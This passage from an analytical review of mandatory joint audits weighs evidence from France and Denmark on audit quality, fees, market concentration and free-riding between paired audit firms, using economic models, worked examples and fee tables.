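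Their first measure was again abnormal accruals. They predicted each company's working capital from its sales and the previous year's ratio between the two, and treated the difference from the actual figure as abnormal. French companies had slightly smaller differences, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant when the researchers left out Britain and Ireland, but not when they compared France only with countries whose legal systems have French origins.

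The second measure, very small increases in profit, gave a worse result for France. Managers dislike reporting a fall in profit, so an unusual number of very small increases suggests that some managers have adjusted the figures and that their auditors have let them. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues counted increases of up to 2 percent over the previous year. After controlling for size, age, market value and bankruptcy risk, they found that the odds of such an increase were about 2.4 times as high for French companies as for the others. They knew of no earlier study linking joint audits to lower quality.

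Slower growth may explain that finding. Revenue grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year at the French companies and 5.1 percent at the others. When growth is slow, profits are more likely to rise by only one or two percent without any manipulation, and the analysis of small increases did not control directly for growth. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2017, so it omits any that had collapsed or shrunk before then, where a careful audit would have mattered most.

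Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, reach the opposite conclusion. They too used a large sample of European companies, and found that France's higher fees go together with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. They interpret the fees as payment for additional effort. They also measured quality by going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive, and report that this evidence supports joint audits too. An auditor who gives such a warning may lose the client, so willingness to give one is a plausible sign of independence.

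This is the best evidence so far that French companies get some benefit from paying two auditors, but it is indirect. Researchers can only estimate audit risk, and the number of warnings in a country also depends on how many of its companies are in financial trouble and on what its insolvency law requires of auditors.

An experiment with Dutch auditors provides contrary evidence on going-concern judgements. Hoos and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, asked senior auditors and partners of a Big 4 firm to judge whether a company could continue in business. Some expected a review by a colleague in their own firm, some expected one by a joint auditor, and the rest expected none. Those who expected a colleague's review were significantly more sceptical than the others, and those with a joint auditor were the least sceptical. The researchers suggest that auditors feel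 less accountable when another firm shares the consequences, which is close to free-riding. However, all three groups took about the same time and considered about as many facts, so the experiment does not show that joint auditors worked less.

The regulator, H3C, defends joint audits mainly by arguing that France has had fewer scandals than similar markets and that no major listed company there has gone bankrupt because of fraud. It says that problems at Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud came to light because each company had two auditors. But the number of scandals in a country depends on what investigators uncover as well as on what auditors prevent. Ledouble, writing shortly after Enron collapsed in the United States, thought that people who congratulated France on escaping such disasters had short memories. He wrote that France had had its share, and that the companies in some recent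 court cases had two or even three auditors.

H3C had a stake in the answer because it supervised the system. Of the regulators that Dijkgraaf and colleagues approached in 13 countries, only H3C clearly favoured joint audits, though Spain's regulator saw some merit in them. H3C had done no empirical study of their effect on quality or fees.

### What else is different about France

All these studies have difficulty separating the effect of joint audits from other differences between France and other countries, because nearly every large French company has joint auditors and hardly any company elsewhere does. In their main analysis, Garcia-Blandon and colleagues use whether a company is French as the variable for joint audit. They acknowledge that other national differences may explain their results. In one check, they matched French companies with similar foreign ones, which removes differences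 in size or debt but not in law.

The length of appointments is one such difference. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a witness said that joint audit, appointments of at least six years and a ban on resigning before the end of the term had together improved French audits and kept the market open. According to H3C, long appointments prevent a company from dismissing an auditor who has raised awkward questions, and let the auditor spread the high cost of the first year over the whole term. Both effects would also occur with a single auditor. Protection from dismissal could make French auditors readier to issue warnings even if the second firm contributed nothing. Spreading the first-year cost should make audits cheaper, in which case the fee comparisons understate what joint audit costs.

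The rules on joint audit and long terms also interact. The two auditors' appointments usually end in different years, so when one auditor is replaced, the other already knows the company, and the two do not face the pressure of renewal at the same time. An effect that depends on both rules might not appear in a country that copied only one.

Lasting legal differences between countries can explain a gap in fees just as well as joint audit can, so the 40 percent figure is best read as an upper estimate unless something else in France holds fees down. Biswas and colleagues also used recent legislation in other European countries, so some of the variation they studied comes from outside France. Where French companies do no better on accruals than Italian or British ones, joint audit could still be helping if some other feature of France made its accounts worse, but no study has identified such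 a feature.

### More firms able to audit large companies

The other argument for joint audit is that it increases competition. A medium-sized firm that could not audit a multinational alone can take on part of the work, learn from it and bid for more next time. Forvis Mazars' *The Benefits of Joint Audit* calls this the only proven way for new firms to enter the market for large multinational clients. Forvis Mazars is also the main example, and is among the firms that would lose most if France dropped the requirement. As Mazars, it ranked third in France in 2020 with 14 percent of audit engagements, behind Deloitte and EY but ahead of PwC and KPMG, according to Audit Analytics' *Who Audits Public Companies*.

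H2A must report on the market every three years. Its figures for public-interest entities show how far the work has spread. The "five largest networks" are the Big 4 and Forvis Mazars.

| Public-interest entities in France | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of appointments held by the five largest networks | 68.2% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Share of audit fees earned by the five largest networks | 88.1% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
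| Audit firms and individual auditors with at least one appointment | 379 | 283 | 219 |
| Total audit fees, in millions of euros | 354 | 354 | 404 |

Each of the five networks earns between 14.6 and 23.3 percent of fees, so none dominates. But the number of auditors active in this market has fallen by 42 percent in six years, partly because there are fewer public-interest entities. Fees rose by 14 percent between 2021 and 2024 while the number of entities fell by 10 percent, so the average fee per entity rose by about 27 percent. H2A attributes the increase to larger and more complex companies as well as higher prices. The fee totals leave out most subsidiaries, which can make up much of a large group's audit.

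In 2024, all 35 French companies in the CAC 40, the leading share index, had at least one auditor from the five largest audit networks, and only one also had an auditor from another network. Auditors from outside the five were more common in the wider SBF 120 index, where 31 of 114 French companies had one, up from 20 of 107 three years earlier.

H2A concludes that joint audit has helped to keep the market diverse, and comparisons with other countries give this some support. According to figures H3C gave Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the Big 4 earned 72 percent of the audit fees from public-interest entities in France in 2018 and held 55 percent of the appointments, against averages of 90 and 70 percent across the European Union. Part of the difference in appointments arises because a company that must hire two separate firms has a second place that the first firm cannot fill. The gap in fees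 is stronger evidence, because it shows that firms outside the Big 4 were earning substantial sums.

However, Kermiche and Piot, in a study that Dijkgraaf and colleagues discuss, found that France's lower concentration was due to Mazars alone. The number of main competitors fell from eight to five between 1997 and 2003, although joint audit was in force throughout. An older comparison of 15 European countries is also evidence against a simple link between joint audit and lower concentration. From 1998 to 2004, the top four firms had an average market share of 49.2 percent in France and 47.7 percent in Germany, which did not require joint audits.

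Joint audit may well have kept a fifth large firm in business, which would be valuable if one of the Big 4 failed. The evidence that it brings new firms into the audits of the largest companies is much weaker. The law allows those companies to choose both auditors from the five biggest networks, and 83 of the 114 in the SBF 120 do. H2A still urges them to appoint a medium-sized firm as one of their two auditors.

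## How a large and a small audit firm divide the work

H2A recommends pairing a medium-sized firm with one of the largest, but theory predicts that free-riding will be worst in this pairing. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) built the first formal model of joint audits in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* The European Commission was then considering a rule that large companies must hire at least one auditor from outside the Big 4, and Deng and colleagues concluded that such a rule could damage audit quality.

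### One big firm, two big firms, or one of each

In the model, quality means the precision of the audit evidence. When an auditor estimates the value of an office building, for example, precision is one divided by the variance of the error in the estimate, so higher precision leaves less doubt about the value. If two auditors make independent errors, their precisions add up, and two equally good estimates are together twice as precise as either. This is the usual argument that two auditors are better than one, and it depends on the assumption that each works as hard as it would alone.

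Deng and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared three arrangements: an audit by one big firm, a joint audit by two big firms, and a joint audit by a big firm and a small one. They assumed that a big firm gathers evidence more cheaply than a small one, so each further gain in precision costs it less. They also assumed that a big firm bears a larger part of the cost when the accounts turn out to be wrong, because it has more to lose from lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

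In one economic model of joint audits, two big firms together produce exactly the same precision as one big firm, for lower fees. A big firm and a small one together produce less precision than the big firm alone. This pair also charges less than the big firm alone if the two firms' costs are similar and the big firm bears most of the loss from a misstatement.

The fee results leave out any fixed cost of working together, and a large enough cost would reverse them for two big firms. Coordination may well be expensive, since French companies seem to pay more for audits than similar companies elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues favour another explanation, that the higher French fees pay for more effort and better audits. This is harder to reconcile with the model, in which neither kind of partner raises precision.

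*Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2013) summarises an earlier version of the model that also covered independence. In that version, joint audit made auditors less independent whichever partner the big firm had. A company has to pay more to win over two auditors than one, but it can also shop between them for the more favourable opinion. Kofman and Lawarrée reached the opposite result for supervisors who, unlike joint auditors, report separately and earn a reward for exposing each other.

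### Why equal partners match a single firm

In the earlier example of a fault worth 100, two monitors who split the loss found 36 percent of faults, while one monitor alone found 50 percent. In Deng and colleagues' model, two equal partners do no worse than a single firm, mainly because their work combines differently. In the example, each monitor finds some faults that the other would have found anyway. Precisions in the model add up without this overlap, so the closest match is the total-effort rule, under which the chance of finding the fault is *p*₁ + *p*₂. With that rule and the same effort cost of 100*p*², the example reproduces the model's results.

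A big firm that bears the whole loss still chooses a probability of 0.5. If two big firms bear 50 each, firm 1 minimises 50(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) + 100*p*₁² and chooses 0.25. Firm 2 does the same, so together they also reach 0.5. Splitting the loss halves what each firm gains from a little more checking. But each firm also does half as much checking, and at that level a little more costs half as much as it would cost the single firm. The two effects cancel out, and the total cost of effort falls from 25 to 12.5. As Lobo and colleagues describe the saving, one firm that has to do all the work before a deadline may spend more than two firms that share it.

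Now suppose the second firm is small, pays twice as much for the same thoroughness (200*p*²), and bears 30 of the loss, while the big firm bears 70. The big firm chooses a thoroughness of 0.35 and the small one 0.075.

| Arrangement | Found by each firm | Found in total | Cost of effort | Effort plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 50% | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| Two big firms | 25% and 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
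| One big, one small | 35% and 7.5% | 42.5% | 13.4 | 70.9 |

If fees just cover effort and expected losses, the last column gives the fees. With these shares of the loss, the mixed pair is cheaper than a single firm as long as the small firm's costs are less than about 5.7 times the big firm's.

The mixed pair finds less because the small firm now bears 30 percent of the loss but does little extra checking in response. If the small firm could work as cheaply as the big one, the pair would find 50 percent however they divided the loss. In this version, then, unequal costs lower the total. Unequal liability limits the drop, since the total would be lower still if the small firm bore half the loss.

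Equal partners can still free-ride, even though two of them tie with one big firm. If each had to bear the full 100, the two would find every fault, and at a lower total cost. The tie also depends on the cost of checking rising with the square of thoroughness. If the cost rises with the power 1.5, one firm finds 44 percent of faults and two find 22 percent. If it rises with the cube, one finds 58 percent and two find 82 percent. An equal partner can therefore help or harm, depending on how quickly the cost of checking rises, which nobody has measured for audits.

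### Which pairs do better

Studies within France cannot compare joint audits of large companies with single audits, but they can compare different pairs of audit firms. If Deng and colleagues are right, two Big 4 firms should do better than one Big 4 firm and a smaller firm.

The earliest evidence, from *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009), is consistent with this. The paper measured abnormal accruals that raise reported profits, using 261 yearly observations of French listed companies. These accruals were smaller at companies with one Big 4 auditor than at companies with none, and smaller still at companies with two. But the same ranking would appear if Big 4 firms were better auditors and nobody free-rode. Companies also choose their auditors. Those with many owners and less family control were more likely to hire Big 4 firms, and their accounts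 may have been sounder anyway.

Lobo and colleagues describe two studies that found the reverse. In Chihi and Mhirsi's study of 891 French observations, mixed pairs were associated with lower abnormal accruals than pairs of Big 4 firms. Marmousez examined 177 companies in 2003 to see whether profits reflected bad news faster than good news, a sign of cautious accounting. She found this caution at companies with a mixed pair but not at those with two Big 4 auditors.

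The most detailed evidence for mixed pairs concerns goodwill, the part of the price paid for another business that exceeds the value of its separate assets. Each year the company must test whether the acquired business is still worth what the accounts show, and record a loss, called an impairment, if it isn't. The test relies on managers' own forecasts, so a manager who wants to avoid the loss can assume faster growth. *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2017) found that companies in poor condition were more likely to record an impairment, and recorded larger ones, with a mixed pair than with two Big 4 auditors.

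Their 2013 version covers 316 yearly observations of 91 large companies from 2006 to 2009. In 39 of these observations, the stock market valued the company at less than its book value, which strongly suggests that some of its assets were overvalued. In those cases, companies with mixed pairs recorded an impairment 67 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for companies with two Big 4 auditors. A gap of that size in 39 cases could be due to chance, but the difference was statistically significant after Lobo and colleagues controlled for size, debt, risk and other factors. It was also significant when they used low profits or low cash flow as the sign of trouble.

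Over the whole sample, however, companies with two Big 4 auditors recorded goodwill impairments more often than the others, 52 percent of the time compared with 35 percent. They were less likely to write down goodwill when the market signalled trouble, but not in general. Abnormal accruals did not differ between the two kinds of auditor pair.

Lobo and colleagues attribute the result to unequal risk. A Big 4 firm paired with a small firm knows that it will take most of the blame, whereas two Big 4 firms may each count on the other to object. They cite the French company Marionnaud, whose auditors were KPMG and a small firm, Cofirec. In 2007 the AMF, the French stock market regulator, fined KPMG €100,000 and its partner in charge €40,000 over misstatements from 2002 to 2004. It cleared Cofirec, finding that the small firm "had neither the resources nor the ability" to detect the irregularities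 in its cross-review. The decision supports Deng and colleagues' assumption about who bears the loss, but it is hard to reconcile with H3C's use of Marionnaud as a success for joint audit. It also gives small firms less reason to acquire the ability to check, since lacking it can excuse them from blame.

The argument about unequal risk is compatible with the model. In the table above, the big firm finds 35 percent of faults beside a small partner and only 25 percent beside another big firm. The mixed pair finds less in total because the small firm adds so little. But a goodwill test often depends on one difficult valuation, which makes it a best-shot case, and there the mixed pair finds 35 percent and the two big firms 25. The mixed pair could therefore be better at challenging a valuation even though it is worse at working through a large pile of invoices. Also, a share price below book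 value is public, so an auditor only has to insist that managers act on it. The goodwill results are therefore weak evidence about how much checking each pair does.

*Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) uses a much larger sample of 440 companies from 2014 to 2023, with 3,590 yearly observations from France, 510 from Morocco and 300 from Tunisia, all of which require joint audits. It sorts the auditors into six types of pair and finds no statistically significant difference in quality between most of them, whether the companies are small or large. Including an industry specialist made no significant difference in most pairs either. The paper suggests that mandatory joint audit may itself even out quality, though crude measures of quality could produce the same result. Still, with this many observations, a large and general advantage for either kind of pair should have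 been visible, so the earlier findings probably hold only for particular samples or accounts.

### Fees as a record of effort

To find out whether the smaller firm does its share, researchers need to know how much work each firm did. The French duty to balance the work applies mainly to hours, which companies don't publish. Companies do publish each auditor's fees, so researchers use each firm's share of those instead.

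That share can be badly misleading. The AMF's *Survey of fees paid to statutory auditors and their networks for 2009* (2010) found that several of the largest French companies paid one audit firm far more than the other. At some of them, the imbalance nearly disappeared when the regulator counted only fees for the parent company.

| Company, 2009 | Auditors | Split of fees, whole group | Split of fees, parent company |
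|---|---|---|---|
| Michelin | PwC and Corévise | 91–9 | 50–50 |
| Suez Environnement | EY and Mazars | 73–27 | 55–45 |
| Danone | PwC and Mazars | 66–34 | 57–43 |
| Axa | PwC and Mazars | 83–17 | 86–14 |
| Peugeot | PwC and Mazars | 75–25 | 71–29 |

The fee table in Michelin's *2010 Registration Document* explains the first row. PwC and Corévise each earned €185,000 for auditing the parent company's own accounts and the group's consolidated accounts. PwC earned another €2.7 million from foreign subsidiaries, where Corévise earned nothing, so by fees for the whole group Michelin had one of the most lopsided joint audits in France. Unlike PwC, a small French firm lacks the foreign offices needed to audit a tyre factory abroad. According to H3C's *Avis 2012-01* (2012), audits of subsidiaries' own accounts don't count towards the balance that French rules require.

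Smaller companies divided the fees even less evenly. At Vilmorin, Somfy and Hi Media, a Big 4 firm took 94 percent. Four other companies had splits between 85–15 and 90–10, but their fees were properly balanced at the parent company. A partner from outside the Big 4 does not always earn much less. Lagardère's *Fees paid to the Statutory Auditors and members of their networks* shows that in 2011 the group paid Mazars €3.47 million and EY €3.53 million for auditing its accounts, with most of the work in subsidiaries.

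Fees for the parent company are a better guide, but they have faults too. The AMF notes that they may include the cost of coordinating the worldwide audit. Firms also charge different rates. *Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), a comparison of 349 French and 48 Moroccan companies, finds that French companies pay the most for two Big 4 firms and less for a Big 4 firm with a local one. If a Big 4 firm charges €200 an hour and a small firm €100, equal hours produce a fee split of 67–33, which understates the small firm's share of the work and falls outside the range that H3C presumes to be balanced.

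When fees include payment for risk, the small firm's share of the fees can overstate its share of the work. In the worked example, where fees cover expected losses as well as effort, the small firm earns 26 percent of the fees but accounts for only 8 percent of the spending on effort. Hours would also be an incomplete measure of each firm's contribution, since H3C points out that equal hours cannot make up for a marked difference in experience between the two teams.

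### Does an even split produce better audits?

Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018), in *Joint Audits*, tested the idea behind the French rule on data from large listed companies in France. The more evenly the two firms shared the fees, the lower the audit quality and the higher the total fees, which is the opposite of what the rule was meant to achieve. They measured quality by abnormal accruals and by cosmetic earnings management, in which managers nudge a profit of, say, €19.9 million up to €20 million because the rounder figure looks much better. If many managers do this, the second digits of reported profits include too many zeros and too few nines. The results held when they kept only the 452 observations with exactly two auditors.

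Haak and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on audit hours and did not know how well fees reflected the division of work. They also noted the common criticism that accruals models are poor at distinguishing manipulation from ordinary business.

More recent evidence only partly supports this. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) applies the same fee-share measure to 347 listed companies in France and Morocco. In France, the split had no statistically significant relationship with audit quality or with how long the auditors took to report. In Morocco, more uneven splits were associated with lower quality and later reports. Total fees were higher with uneven splits in both countries, which contradicts Haak and colleagues' result for France. Among large companies, the split made little difference to any of these outcomes. *Assessment of joint audit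 mission quality in Tunisia* (Abdelmoula, 2023) also found no significant link between the distribution of work and audit quality.

The findings on fees may conflict because of how the split is measured. A group with many foreign subsidiaries pays more for its audit, and most of the extra money goes to the firm with the international network. Uneven splits and high fees can therefore occur together without one causing the other. This effect may be weaker among the largest companies, most of which operate abroad, and the cost of coordinating two equally involved firms may be easier to see there.

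### Free-riding or specialisation

A lopsided split may mean that the junior firm is leaving the work to its partner, or that the two have sensibly given most of the work to the firm that does it more cheaply. The worked example shows why the split alone can't tell us which. The cheapest way for the mixed pair to find 42.5 percent of faults is for the big firm to find two thirds of that share, at a cost of 12.0. Left to themselves, the firms split the finds 82–18, at a cost of 13.4. An even split would cost 13.5. Some imbalance is therefore efficient, but free-riding adds more, and in this example requiring an equal split would waste about as much as free-riding does. Free-riding does more harm by reducing the total number of faults found. The pair would find 75 percent, rather than 42.5 percent, if each firm bore the full 100.

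The reasons for a split are more informative than its size, and H3C relied on them in its 2012 opinion. The regulator accepted an uneven split where one firm had special expertise outside accounting, such as valuing pension obligations, or where the company organised its accounts by division or region. It did not accept a shortage of staff or ignorance of the relevant accounting rules as reasons, because each auditor must be able to review the other's work and take over parts of it later. Splits more uneven than 70–30 were presumed unacceptable unless the auditors had good reasons, and no reason could justify a split of 90–10 or more uneven.

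It also rejected a policy that some groups called the "single auditor". These groups wanted one main contact and uniform methods, and kept the second firm's share as small as possible. This leaves the small firm too little time to form its own view, so the result is close to a single audit signed by two firms, even if the small firm is not shirking.

Haak and colleagues provide the best evidence for specialisation. They note, however, that a very uneven joint audit resembles a single audit, so their results could equally mean that a second firm is of little use however the work is divided. The Moroccan results are consistent with free-riding, but they could also be explained by small firms working hard without the necessary skills. For large French groups, much of the imbalance in published fees comes from the location of their subsidiaries and should not be counted as free-riding. Axa and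 Peugeot are more interesting because Mazars had the network to audit large groups, yet earned a small share of the fees even at the parent company. Records of hours and cross-reviews from audits like these would show whether the junior firm relied on its partner's work or checked it, but they were not available for the studies of fee shares.

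## Denmark: what followed the end of mandatory joint audit in 2005

Denmark allows a more direct comparison of joint and single audits than France does, because for decades it required listed companies to have two auditors, and it ended that requirement in 2005.

### Two signatures and no rule on sharing the work

According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, Danish law required listed and state-owned companies to have two auditors independent of each other from 1930 to 2004. H3C dates the requirement for listed companies to 1973. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, 2022) traces how the French and Danish systems diverged. In the 1980s, large audit networks tried to get around the rule in both countries. The main French association of auditors responded with a series of new regulations, while local Danish firms defended the system mostly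 with words.

Danish law did not specify how the two auditors should share the work or the fees. A 1995 note recommended that both take part in every stage, from planning to cross-review, but it set no minimum share for either. One firm often billed more than 80 percent of the fees, a split that H3C would presume unacceptable in France. Danes began to speak of the "lunch auditor", who came to a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed the report. Such cases were apparently not widespread, but the name came to be associated with joint audit in general.

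In the Danish Ministry of Economic and Business Affairs' *Green Paper* letter to the European Commission, from the 2010–11 parliamentary session, the minister wrote of joint audits in general that the work "was in fact only carried out by one of the auditors", although both were equally responsible for it. The letter gives no figures, and the ministry was defending its own country's reform. The claim was also too sweeping, since researchers who looked at fees for 2002 found companies where both firms had a significant part in the audit.

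A second auditor who signs without checking much may be doing what the company wanted rather than free-riding. A company that hires a second firm only because the law requires it has an incentive to give that firm as little work as possible. The 80 percent figure may also exaggerate the imbalance, because Danish companies disclosed fees for the whole group, which can make an even split look uneven, as at Michelin.

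The uneven splits of work weaken any comparison between the old system and the new one. Suppose a joint audit lowers some measure of misreporting by 10 points when both firms do real work, and has no effect when the second auditor's role is nominal. If half the old joint audits were nominal, the average effect is 5 points, and detecting it takes about four times as many companies as detecting a 10-point effect. The Danish results are therefore better evidence about a joint audit rule that doesn't require a particular split of work than about joint audit as France now regulates it.

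### How quickly the second auditor disappeared

Parliament ended the requirement in a financial statements act of June 2001, which took effect for auditors on 1 January 2005. The bill cited unnecessarily high audit costs, and a single auditor was also assumed to have a better view of the whole company. H3C adds that a major scandal at a listed company came before the vote. Because the two-auditor rule applied to listed companies, the scandal probably weakened the case for keeping it.

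Companies could choose to keep two auditors, but most did not. According to H3C, 68 percent of listed companies had a single auditor in 2005, 78 percent in 2006 and 82 percent in 2007. In 2009, 19 of 182 companies still had more than one auditor, and by 2019 only 2 percent did. The speed of this decline suggests most companies thought a second auditor added too little value for the price. It is weaker evidence about the value to investors, who benefit from a careful audit but do not negotiate with the auditors.

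### What happened to fees

Danish companies first had to publish their audit fees for 2002, when the two-auditor rule was still in force. Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2008), in *Determinants of audit fees*, studied all 126 non-financial companies listed in Copenhagen that year. They used a standard regression to explain each company's fee by its size, complexity, risk and auditors. Among larger companies, audits in which both firms had a significant stake cost less than audits in which one firm dominated. Smaller companies showed no such saving, and hiring a second Big 4 firm did not raise the fee further.

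Thinggaard and Kiertzner attribute the saving to competition between the two auditors, which is plausible because a company with two active auditors can move work from one to the other. But two equal firms might also charge less because each did less work, and the study had no data on hours. All the companies had two auditors by law, so the study compares balanced joint audits with lopsided ones and does not estimate what one auditor alone would have charged, although the working paper by Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2006) describes the result as a reduction in fees from having two independent auditors.

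*Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) modelled both the level of audit fees and the change in fees once companies could choose. Companies that switched to one auditor paid less for a short time, but only if one firm had dominated the old joint audit. *Joint Audit and the Market Perception*, a master's thesis by El-Hamdi at Erasmus University, reports that the reduction was statistically significant only in the first year. Holm and Thinggaard argue that a dominant auditor has more reason to offer an opening discount, and that the discounts do not seem to reflect lasting gains in efficiency. The saving should have lasted if coordination between two firms had been a large yearly expense.

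The evidence for the condition about dominant auditors is weak. In a 2011 paper, as Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarise it, the same two researchers also found a discount only in the first year, but traced it mainly to companies where both auditors had held a significant stake in the audit, the reverse of the published result. Denmark has few listed companies, and dividing those that switched to a single auditor by their former type of audit leaves even fewer in each group, so a modest change in method or sample could plausibly reverse the finding.

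A third study by Holm and Thinggaard covers 2005 to 2007 and, according to El-Hamdi, is the first to test Deng and colleagues' model. *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?* (Velte, 2017) reports its main result, that joint audits by a big and a small firm cost more than single audits when the small firm's share was below 25 percent. Holm and Thinggaard suggest this may be a sign of free-riding, because the big firm wants compensation for doing nearly all the work. In the earlier worked example, however, a joint audit by a big and a small firm was cheaper than a single audit unless the small firm's costs were far higher or working together added a cost. The Danish result could therefore come from coordination costs even if neither firm shirked.

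*Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) covers the longest period of any of the studies. It follows non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010, three years before the change and six after it. Companies with joint audits paid higher fees, however fees were measured. The difference shrank over time, which fits Holm and Thinggaard's finding that the savings from switching to a single auditor did not last.

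Earlier versions of this study, on the same country and years, had reached a different result. *Struggle over joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger and Kettunen, 2012; Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2013) found no significant link between joint audit and either audit fees or total fees, which include consulting and other services. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues' review, three of whose four authors also wrote the Danish study, describes another result from 2012, in which audit fees were higher under joint audit but total fees were no different. They thought companies had probably shifted spending between audit and other services.

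Such a shift is hard to trace in Danish disclosures. Companies reported two categories of fees until 2007 and four from 2008, and they classified some services differently. One company, for example, counted "other assurance services" as audit work and another did not. To deal with this, the published article also tests total fees. Still, the premium is absent in two versions and present in the third, so it probably depends on details of the sample or the model. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for higher fees in France.

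Lesage and colleagues also found that the Big 4's share of the market in their sample grew after 2005. Before the change, concentration had fallen in Denmark, according to a comparison of European countries cited by Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues. Only the French and Danish audit markets became significantly less concentrated after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. This pattern supports the claim that joint audit keeps smaller firms in the market, but mergers between audit firms also affect concentration, and Lesage and colleagues warn that the role of joint audit is very hard to isolate.

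### What happened to audit quality

None of the Danish studies of accounts found a significant change in quality. Lesage and colleagues found no significant link between joint audit and abnormal accruals, a weak measure of quality. They also tested whether profits clustered around targets that managers like to reach. They could not compare going-concern warnings or corrections to published accounts because both were too rare in Denmark.

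In *From joint to single audits*, Holm and Thinggaard (2018) compared abnormal accruals under three arrangements from 2005 to 2007: a single Big 4 firm, a joint audit by two big firms, and a joint audit with only one big firm. Deng and colleagues' model predicts equal audit quality for the first two and lower quality for the third. Holm and Thinggaard found no evidence of a difference between the single firm and either kind of pair. This is weak support for the model's prediction about two big firms, because they also found no evidence of the lower quality it predicts for mixed pairs.

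Holm and Thinggaard also surveyed the companies' chief financial officers, most of whom thought that a single Big 4 firm provided the same quality as a joint audit with one or two Big 4 firms. Unlike researchers, they had seen the audits from inside. But finance chiefs are responsible for the accounts under review, and a more demanding auditor makes their work harder. Those who had dropped one of their two auditors also had a reason to believe that audit quality had not fallen.

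El-Hamdi used share prices instead, reasoning that investors react more strongly to reported profits they trust. He measured this reaction in 751 quarterly observations of Danish companies and 3,654 of French ones from 2003 to 2006, with France as the comparison because it kept mandatory joint audits. The reaction became stronger in Denmark relative to France, which he takes as approval of the reform. The result could equally mean that investors trusted companies that chose to keep two auditors, since the thesis did not separate them from those that switched to one. Still, if investors had relied on the second auditor, one would expect the reaction to have weakened.

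### How good the experiment was

The change in the law let companies choose between single and joint audits, whereas in a natural experiment an outside event would have made that choice for them. Companies that expected the least from a second auditor, or paid the most for one, had the strongest reason to switch, so the remaining joint audits would be the cheaper or more useful ones. Comparing them with single audits after 2005 would understate what the old rule had cost the average company and overstate any benefit it had brought.

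Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which companies that voluntarily chose joint audits had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings than companies with one auditor. The second auditor may have improved the accounts, or careful companies may have been more willing to pay for a second auditor. The study matched private companies with similar ones to reduce the effect of such differences, but researchers can match companies only on characteristics they can observe.

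Comparing companies before and after 2005 avoids some of this selection, but the results may also reflect other changes over the period. In 2005, listed groups across the European Union had to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which changed how they calculated profits and gave their auditors new work. The shift from joint to single audits therefore largely coincided with the change in standards. Lesage and colleagues found the two changes so closely correlated that they also tested companies with and without IFRS separately. Separate tests remove the overlap, but they use smaller samples, and the IFRS sample consists largely of companies that were free to choose whether to have a joint audit.

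If IFRS raised audit fees in the same years that companies dropped their second auditors, the increase would hide some of the saving. The effect of IFRS on abnormal accruals is harder to predict. The comparison with France in El-Hamdi's thesis helps separate the effects of the two changes because French companies also adopted IFRS, though the standards may have changed Danish accounts more or less than French ones.

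The financial crisis disrupted the later years of Lesage and colleagues' data. Sales fell, and inventories and unpaid bills changed in unusual ways, which makes it harder to identify abnormal accruals with a statistical model. By then about nine in ten companies had a single auditor, so any distortion from the crisis mostly affected the data on single audits. Holm and Thinggaard's 2018 study avoids this problem because its data end before the crisis, but they cover only three years, none of them under the mandate.

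Parliament voted to end the mandate in 2001, so auditors knew more than three years ahead that many second appointments would end. A second auditor that expected to lose the client had little reason to learn its business. The fees for 2002, and the three mandated years in Lesage and colleagues' sample, may therefore come from the period when joint audit was least active.

### What a finding of no difference can rule out

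A result that is not statistically significant means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large one, and a confidence interval shows how large. An illustration with the company numbers for 2009 gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that abnormal accruals vary between companies with a standard deviation of 8 percent of total assets, and that we compare the 19 companies with more than one auditor with the other 163. The standard error of the difference is then

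8 × √(1/19 + 1/163) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 3.8 points either side of the estimate. Even if the two groups had the same average in the sample, the true difference could be as large as 3.8 percent of assets in either direction. For a company that earns 5 percent on its assets, that is about three quarters of a year's profit. If half the joint audits were nominal and had no effect, the interval for the genuine ones would be twice as wide.

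The actual studies are more informative than this illustration because they pool several years and control for other causes of accruals. Pooling helps less than the number of observations suggests, since a company's figures tend to be similar from one year to the next. The Danish studies also examined many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different countries would be. Together they make it unlikely that ending the rule led to a large and general rise in manipulated profits, but a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

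They are even less informative about rare, serious failures, which were the main reason for having a second auditor. Suppose that 5 percent of 182 companies, or about nine, have a serious fault in their accounts each year. In the earlier example, a single big firm misses half the faults and a mixed pair misses 57.5 percent. At those rates, mixed pairs would miss about two more faults than single big firms across all of Denmark in three years, far too few to show up in the market's average accruals.

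## Why measures of audit quality do not settle the question

Studies of joint audit compare accruals, fees and auditors' warnings because nobody can observe audit quality directly. When an auditor finds an error, the company usually corrects it before publishing the accounts, and outsiders never hear of it. When the auditor misses an error and nobody else notices it, the public likewise sees only a set of accounts and a clean report.

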